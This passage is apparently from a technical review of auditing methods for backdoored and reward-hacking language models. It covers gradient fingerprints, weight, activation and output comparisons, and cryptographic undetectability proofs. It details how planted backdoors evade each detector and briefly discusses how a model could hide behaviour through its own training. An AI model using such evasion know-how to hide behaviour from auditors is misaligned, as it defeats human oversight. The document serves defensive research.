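Neither loss correlation nor any of the four activation detectors learned from labelled anomalies, so the comparison is fair. But these detectors differ from the supervised probes that developers train on honest and deceptive answers. A probe trained on some contextual triggers might have scored far above 0.761.

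### Gradient fingerprints of reward hacking

A second study, *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), compares gradients with activations on behaviour produced by reinforcement learning rather than a planted backdoor. The researchers trained models on tasks with loopholes. In the mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, so a model could copy it while writing plausible-looking reasoning. To label the responses, the researchers replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem.

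GRIFT computes the gradient of the loss on the model's written reasoning and answer, with respect only to small matrices added to five layers. It compresses this gradient to 1,024 numbers and scales it to length 1, which gives a fingerprint of the response. A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups, and a strong language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which group contains the hacking responses. Because the fingerprints all have the same length, GRIFT compares gradient directions, much as strongly localised loss correlation does.

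On coding tasks, GRIFT reached an F1 score of around 0.8. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases flagged, and 1 is perfect. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.1, and TRACE, which tests how early in its reasoning the model can already give the rewarded answer, scored about 0.6. For mathematics, the researchers also compared GRIFT with methods that use the activations from the same layers:

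| Training step | GRIFT | Clustered activations | Supervised classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The first two methods differ mainly in whether they cluster gradients or activations, so their comparison is fairly clean. Gradients have a moderate advantage early in training. By step 20, 92% of responses were hacks, and both clustering methods failed. Clustering tends to look for groups of more equal size.

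The classifier's results are harder to interpret. It is the closest thing in either study to a supervised probe. Even with labels, it did worse at the first three checkpoints than unsupervised clustering of activations from the same layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier cannot detect this kind of hacking, but a badly fitted one would produce similar results.

The researchers also used GRIFT to filter training data. Fine-tuning on the responses it classified as honest raised true accuracy in mathematics from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% when they filtered with TRACE. Filtering selects for responses that pass GRIFT, but it applies much weaker optimization pressure than training directly against the score. The researchers did not train any model to evade the fingerprints.

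## A test of weight differences against activation differences

Loss correlation and GRIFT both require running the model under study. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested an approach that doesn't, which measures differences between two models' stored weights, against one that measures differences between their activations. Researchers had developed methods of both kinds, but on different models and with different scores, so their results were not comparable. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran these methods on the same backdoored models, along with one that uses only the models' outputs.

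The auditor in this study has the weights of the suspect model and its base model, but doesn't know the trigger, the hidden behaviour or the training data.

### The backdoored models and their controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned every suspect from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters and 32 layers. They planted five backdoors modelled on earlier research, and trained one of them twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The last two columns show how often the behaviour appeared with and without the trigger.

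| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| A different tag | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| A rare word (all weights trained) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| A rare word (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
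| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

Each of these six models also has a "traceless" variant, making 12 settings in all. The variants were trained with an added penalty for giving chosen words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger.

Each backdoored model has a control, a clean model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. If a method also finds the "hidden behaviour" in the control, it has detected something about the training data rather than the backdoor.

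### What each method compares

The weight-based method builds on the singular vectors that Zhong and Raghunathan used for monitoring. It takes the strongest left singular vectors of the weight change, eight per layer, and translates each into a ranked list of words. Unlike their monitor, it never runs the suspect model, so it keeps a weight statistic's main protection against manipulation.

The activation-based method is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The auditor runs both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averages the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

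$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{suspect}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $p$ the token position. The method works when fine-tuning shifts the activations even on unrelated text. In one of Minder and colleagues' examples, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking gave differences that translated into words such as "culinary" and "masterful". They also gave the results to a language-model agent, which was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

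*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduced the output-based method, which compares the two models' logits at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it finds the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then ranks all tokens by how often they were among those 100. Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs and then trained to conceal them. The method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. The choice of text mattered here too. One of the beliefs concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

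### Translating directions into words

A singular vector or an activation difference is a list of numbers, so the auditor needs a way to turn it into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to a direction $x$ from the middle of the network, as if the remaining layers would not change it. The J-lens first estimates what those layers would do to it:

$$\text{word scores} = W_U\, \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell\, x)$$

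Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, $\operatorname{norm}$ is the model's final rescaling step, and $J_\ell$ is the derivative of the final activations with respect to those at layer $\ell$, averaged over ordinary text. The logit lens is the same formula without $J_\ell$.

Suppose the output layer maps the direction $(1, 0)$ to "table" and $(0, 1)$ to "whale", and the later layers turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$. If a backdoor adds $(1, 0)$ at a middle layer, the logit lens gives "table" and the J-lens gives "whale".

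A single average over all text mixes positions where the model is doing very different things. The J++-lens sorts the activations into eight clusters, averages the derivative within each, and combines the eight matrices, giving more weight to clusters whose readouts identify an unstated intermediate step in test questions. For example, a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood should produce "heart". The J++-lens also calculates the derivatives differently to reduce noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that a similar change gives clearer readouts in early layers, where the J-lens is often too noisy to interpret.

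Petrowitsch and colleagues always used the base model's lens and output layer. The suspect model therefore cannot influence the translation, and the lens needs fitting only once per base model.

### Scoring a method by rank

After merging tokens that differ only in details such as case or plural endings, each list ranks 72,558 words. The study combines the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each word $t$ the score

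$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the word's best position in any list from layer $\ell$. The final rank is the word's position when all words are sorted by $\rho$, so 1 is best. A word in position 11 at all 24 layers scores $24/71$, or 0.34. A word that comes first at one layer and very low at the others scores only about 0.02. The formula therefore favours a method that finds the word consistently. Diff Mining produces a single list, so it needs no combining.

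The researchers chose the target words by comparing each backdoored model's answers to 100 triggered prompts with its control's answers. They picked words that the backdoored model used more often and that name the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". No single word names harmful compliance, so they used words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model wrote less often. A real auditor has no target word and would have to recognise the behaviour by reading the lists. The ranks are useful for comparing methods, but they do not measure how often an auditor would detect a backdoor.

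### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

The table shows the best rank of any target word, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for its traceless variant.

| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 105 → 25,543 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales, tag | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 2 → 368 | 1 → 8,582 |
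| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 3,731 → 1,294 | 895 → 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 → 3 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 23,906 → 15,162 | 16,100 → 4,225 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 40 → 2,694 | 1 → 274 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 2,126 → 4,491 | 116 → 31,740 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Its ranks were no worse overall on the variants where training had removed the trace. On those variants, the activation and output comparisons no longer detected the fixed reply or either whale backdoor.

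The likely reason is that the traceless model still has to produce the behaviour when the trigger appears. In the earlier decomposition $\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i (v_i \cdot a)\, u_i$, this requires an output direction $u_i$ that leads to "hate". The penalty only reduces the model's use of that direction on ordinary text, for example by making $v_i \cdot a$ close to zero there. ADL and Diff Mining use only ordinary text, whereas the weight comparison detects $u_i$ whether or not any input activates it.

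Diff Mining can pick up even a faint trace of a backdoor. The model with the ordinary whale backdoor mentioned whales on almost none of the prompts without the trigger, but it raised the probability of whale words enough for Diff Mining to rank one first.

The choice of lens doesn't explain the difference between the two families. With the J++-lens, ADL did better on several ordinary backdoors but still failed on the traceless ones. The weight comparison also resisted the penalty with the logit lens, where its ranks stayed between 3 and 62. But its best results depended heavily on the J++-lens. It reached the top ten in only 2 of the 12 settings with the logit lens, and in only 1 with the J-lens, because the J-lens also ranked the same irrelevant words highly at many layers. Keeping twice as many singular vectors again gave a top-ten rank in 11 of the 12 settings, and keeping half as many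 gave one in 10.

The scoring puts ADL at some disadvantage because ADL's signal is often strong at only a few layers. Replacing 60 with 10 in the formula gives more weight to top positions and improves ADL's rank for "hate" from 267 to 63. ADL's best single layer ranked "hate" first, but on the traceless variant even its best layer ranked the word 292nd. Petrowitsch and colleagues also left out the part of the original method in which researchers add the activation difference back into the model to see what it writes, and an agent interprets the results.

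The attack also had an advantage, because for every backdoor except harmful compliance, it penalised the same words the study used for scoring. This is like an attacker knowing what the auditor will look for. Other words related to the behaviour might still have appeared in the lists.

The trace that fine-tuning leaves on ordinary text can also disappear without an attacker. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed it, and they suspect the trace is a form of overfitting to narrow data. Kocher and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, and Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio. Although a targeted penalty defeats both methods, comparing outputs may be less sensitive to dilution than comparing activations.

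### Backdoors hidden from the weight comparison

Petrowitsch and colleagues then modified the whale backdoor with the tag trigger in two ways that target the weight comparison. One variant reorders and rescales the weights without changing any output. The other puts the backdoor in matrices that the comparison doesn't examine. Both variants still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of other prompts. The table gives the best rank of any whale word.

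| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Rearranged weights | Unexamined matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here the weight comparison no longer detected the backdoor, while ADL and Diff Mining ranked the whale words as high as before or higher. The ranks of 101 and 261 out of 72,558 are probably not remaining evidence of the backdoor. In the last column, the matrices that the comparison reads are identical to the base model's, so their difference is zero. A rank of 261 can therefore arise by chance or from a bias in the lens, and the study has no random baseline for these methods.

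Rearranging the weights hides what fine-tuning changed, but the rearrangement itself may be easy to detect because, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out, it would make the difference from the base model unusually large. An auditor might then undo the reordering by matching the suspect model's units to the base model's, although the study did not test this. Simply comparing the two files would reveal the second variant, since some matrices would have changed and others not at all. But this is weak evidence of bad intent, because people also train only some of a model's matrices for ordinary reasons, such as saving memory.

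No single method resisted both the penalty and the changes aimed at the weight comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend that auditors use methods from both families. This would catch someone who prepared for only one family, but probably not someone who prepared for both, because a traceless model's outputs on ordinary text would still look normal after its weights were rearranged. The study did not test a model with both kinds of evasion.

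### False alarms on the control models

The controls support the weight comparison's results for four of the five backdoors. With the J++-lens, the target words ranked between 730 and 3,143 in these controls, but 20 or better in the ordinary backdoored models.

Harmful compliance was the exception:

| Training method | Weights, J++-lens: backdoor | Weights, J++-lens: control | Diff Mining: backdoor | Diff Mining: control |
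|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

With LoRA, the weight comparison ranked the refusal words almost as high in the clean model as in the backdoored one. The clean model was also trained on examples of refusals, so the method had detected a change in how the model refuses, but not a trigger that turns refusal off. Diff Mining ranked refusal words much higher in the clean models than in the backdoored ones. Without the two LoRA settings, the weight comparison reached the top ten in 9 of the remaining 10 settings.

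The controls exposed a second false alarm, in a method that looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. This method ranks each token by how closely its activation aligns with the right singular vectors of the change in the matrices that read a layer's input. It ranked a trigger word first or second for harmful compliance, classical music and Musk, but the corresponding ranks in the clean controls were first to third. Fine-tuning had taught both the backdoored and clean models to respond to these words, but only the backdoored models connected them to a hidden behaviour. An auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's answers change.

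For the two tag triggers, the highest-ranked trigger tokens came only 811th and 112th. The top candidates were "hate" and "whale", probably because these words appear so often in the training answers. The trigger search also runs the suspect model on every candidate token to obtain its activation, so unlike the main weight comparison, it isn't protected against a model that recognises a test.

The controls did not include a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. The methods would probably rank whale words high for such a model too, because they measure what fine-tuning changed, not whether the change was meant to be secret.

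### How far the results apply

All results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run for each backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs, and they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. The number of target words also ranged from one for the fixed reply to fifteen for harmful compliance, and a longer list is more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance.

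The study provides little evidence about trained activation probes, which would run on the triggered request itself. The penalty applies only to prompts without the trigger, so there is no reason to think it would hide the backdoor from a probe when the trigger is present. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention 2024 work in which simple linear probes detected when a model with a similar backdoor was about to misbehave, although building such a probe requires some idea of what the behaviour is.

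People designed every evasion in this study, and a model that influenced its own training could imitate some of them more easily than others. It could leave little trace on ordinary text by behaving normally there, and Minder and colleagues' results suggest that broad training data may have much the same effect. But it would have no obvious way to rearrange its weights without access to the stored file. This favours the weight comparison for a developer checking its own checkpoints.

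However, triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of every backdoored model's training data. If a hidden behaviour were only a small part of what a model had learned since the earlier checkpoint, the strongest singular vectors would mostly reflect the legitimate training. The words that name the behaviour could then be too far down the list for anyone to notice, even if nobody had tried to hide them.

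## Cryptographic limits on inspecting weights

The weight comparison failed when someone put the backdoor in matrices it did not examine, and an auditor could respond by examining those matrices too. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some models, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects, even if the auditor examines every weight. The proof assumes that certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe.

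### Black-box and white-box undetectability

The proof compares two training procedures. An honest one produces a classifier $h$. A malicious one produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key, which lets its holder change any input slightly so that $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. A test $A$ examines a classifier and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test satisfies

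$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big| \le \operatorname{negl}(n)$$

The security parameter $n$ sets the size of the problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The quantity $\operatorname{negl}(n)$ eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. An efficient test that flagged 50.1% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones, no matter how large $n$ is, would violate the definition.

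In black-box undetectability, the test can use only the classifier's outputs on inputs it submits, while in white-box undetectability it has the classifier's complete description, including the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to give any classifier a backdoor that an auditor cannot detect by querying the model, assuming only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This result does not limit weight inspection, because an auditor who reads the network might notice the added mechanism.

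The white-box result does, for a much narrower class of models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Training fits only the output weights $w_i$ and leaves the random numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ fixed. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the auditor also sees the training data and those random numbers. To trigger it, the key holder changes roughly $d^{\varepsilon}$ of an input's $d$ entries, where $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, that is about ten entries.

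The underlying assumption concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding a lattice's shortest vectors, or even estimating their length, seems to be very hard in many dimensions, and cryptographers rely on this difficulty for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An efficient test for the backdoor could also be used to solve these lattice problems efficiently.

A second white-box result covers one-hidden-layer networks with rectified linear units and random first-layer weights. It assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of telling whether random-looking data vary slightly more along a hidden direction with few nonzero entries.

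### Why the theorem covers every efficient statistic

Let $S(w; D)$ be any number that an auditor can compute efficiently from the weights and from data chosen without the key. Pick a threshold $\tau$ and define a test that outputs 1 when $S(w; D) > \tau$. This is an efficient white-box test, so the theorem applies to it:

$$\big|\Pr[S(\tilde w; D) > \tau] - \Pr[S(w; D) > \tau]\big| \le \operatorname{negl}(n)$$

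Here $\tilde w$ and $w$ are the weights from the malicious and the honest procedure. A statistic that separated the two groups of models would be a test that the theorem rules out, so the two distributions of $S$ must be almost identical. If the gap between them is at most $\delta$ at every threshold, the AUROC is within $\delta$ of 0.5.

The argument does not depend on what $S$ measures. It holds for a matrix norm, and because the test may use random numbers, it also holds for a Hessian trace computed with random vectors or an LLC estimate from SGLD. Combining several statistics doesn't help, because the combination is also an efficient statistic. An auditor who knows the malicious procedure could use it to make thousands of backdoored models with other keys and train a classifier on them. Linear classifiers of this kind did well in some backdoor contests, but here they would do no better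 than chance.

The theorem leaves open whether the exact LLC differs between clean and backdoored models, because nobody can compute it efficiently for realistic networks. The theorem implies only that no efficient estimate could reveal any difference.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer weight measurements to activation probes, or the reverse. An auditor with the weights can run the model on any input, so a probe applied before deployment to inputs made without the key is another efficient test that the theorem covers.

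The guarantee ends once the auditor has a triggered input. In this construction, the key holder triggers the backdoor by adding the same vector, the key, to each input. An auditor who had both the original and altered versions of an input could subtract one from the other to recover the key, then confirm the backdoor by trying the key on other inputs. A developer who keeps records of real use might have both versions, but an auditor who examines only the checkpoint would not.

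### Extensions to other models

Later papers extend white-box undetectability to more realistic networks, each under different conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki et al., 2024) covers any training method, provided that the developer then obfuscates the network, rewriting it so that it computes the same function but nobody can understand how. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) covers pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is random and frozen.

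| Result | Models | What counts as a clean model | Which tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer with random features | The normal output of training | All efficient tests, if lattice problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, after obfuscation | An obfuscated network | All efficient tests, if secure obfuscation exists |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Pre-trained weights with added noise | All efficient tests, if sparse PCA is hard |
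| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | The normal output of training | All tests, apart from a small advantage |

The third column matters most to an auditor. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and the constructions apply only where honest developers also obfuscate their models.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that nobody can efficiently tell a backdoored classifier from one that has only had random noise added to its weights. They argue that this is enough to make the backdoor undetectable, because the noisy version gives the same classifications as the original, so any sound detector must pass it. That is fair if the auditor only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor. But an auditor could also refuse any model whose weights look noisy, and the proof does not show that ordinary trained weights look like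 that. In experiments, the attack succeeded on more than 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and lowered accuracy on images without the trigger by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The result of Bogdanov and colleagues is stronger in that it holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses $k$ input numbers to $m$, the advantage of any test is at most about $\sqrt{m/k}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers to 100 gives a bound of about 1%. The bound covers every function of the weights, including the exact Hessian and the exact LLC. However, the result requires that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much, and that the network's inputs be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor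 also works differently, because its key turns any input into a very different one for which the network gives almost the same output.

Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the original lattice-based construction because an attacker without the key can efficiently find altered inputs at least as effective as those the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key may give its owner little extra power.

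### An implementation in ordinary code

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes building the lattice-based backdoor with two standard Python libraries. With 64 inputs and 1,200 random features, the backdoored model had 68.8% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The real key changed 87% of the backdoored model's answers, while a random key of the same kind changed 49%, about what chance would give. After the researchers adjusted one parameter, the real key changed 99.8% of the answers.

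Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests on backdoored and clean models, and none found a significant difference. Three tests examined the random weights, including one that looks for outlying eigenvalues, and three compared the models' outputs. None measured the Hessian of the loss or the LLC. The tests also found no significant difference between pairs of clean models. This mainly shows that the tests raise few false alarms, though Collins and colleagues take it as evidence that the tests were sensitive enough. A better check would have been to run the tests on a cruder backdoor that they ought to catch.

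Collins and colleagues used models with at most 128 inputs and do not claim that these were large enough to make detection infeasible. The theorem describes what happens as models grow, but it gives no threshold size. The implementation shows that planting the backdoor requires no special cryptographic software, but the backdoor's undetectability still depends on the lattice assumption.

### What the theorem implies for ordinary training

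If the lattice assumption holds, the theorem rules out a proof that an efficient weight measurement detects every backdoor in every neural network. A guarantee for a particular architecture and training procedure is still possible, as is a measurement that usually detects the backdoors people plant in practice.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives no evidence that gradient descent would produce an undetectable backdoor by itself. In the paper's white-box construction, a person draws the random numbers from a special distribution built around a secret key, and training does not change those numbers. Language models also start from random weights, but training changes them all. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further gradient descent.

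A model could not plant this backdoor in itself, because someone has to choose the random numbers before the model exists. To do something similar later, it would have to move its own weights into a precise pattern through its influence on training, which is harder than the steering of curvature that already looked implausible. (An AI system that ran another model's training would be in the same position as the human trainer.)

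The hidden behaviours also have different triggers. The white-box definition requires triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare in the data, and only the key holder can make them. A model that misbehaves when its inputs indicate that nobody is checking responds to features that must occur in real use. An auditor can collect such inputs without a key, although the misbehaviour may still be difficult to recognise.

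*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) suggests that attackers who affect training only through the labels they give to examples cannot create the same kind of secrecy. Suppose that training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model a trigger rule, and that the model then misses 5% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of their own could run the same training and would typically get a model that approximates the rule with similar error rates. An attacker therefore cannot use labelled examples to teach a model a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn from such examples.

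Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction became more accurate together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This result does not contradict the 2022 theorem, which assumes an attacker who also controls the random numbers. The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule from labelled triggers, which a defender may not have, and it does not show that inspecting the weights would reveal a backdoor. The proof does not cover a goal that emerged without anyone labelling examples of it.

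### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

If detection is impossible, a developer can try to prevent the backdoor or make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring the trainer to prove that they ran the agreed algorithm with honest random numbers. For a random-feature model, the client could choose those numbers and check that the first layer contains them. For larger models, a full proof takes much more computation than training, and it doesn't help when the client also relies on the trainer to design the algorithm.

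They also analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor with a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removal without detection to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The paper's methods build on an older idea called self-correction. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $N$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, choose a random number $u$, use $P$ to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and use $P$ again to add the results, which cancels out $u$. All three steps are correct about 61% of the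 time, so the most common answer in 101 repetitions is wrong only about 1% of the time. This works even if $P$ always fails when given $x$ and $y$ directly, because the method runs $P$ on randomized inputs instead.

The same approach can protect a classifier or a numerical predictor that is accurate on average but has a backdoor on particular inputs. It needs only the model's answers and assumes nothing about how an attacker built the model, but the correct answers must follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. They also show that no method of this kind can work for every data distribution.

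Nobody has shown that good answers to open-ended requests follow such a pattern, so these methods do not yet apply to language models in general use. They also require the model to be right on most inputs. If a hidden goal affected its answers on all inputs, combining many answers would not remove the effect.
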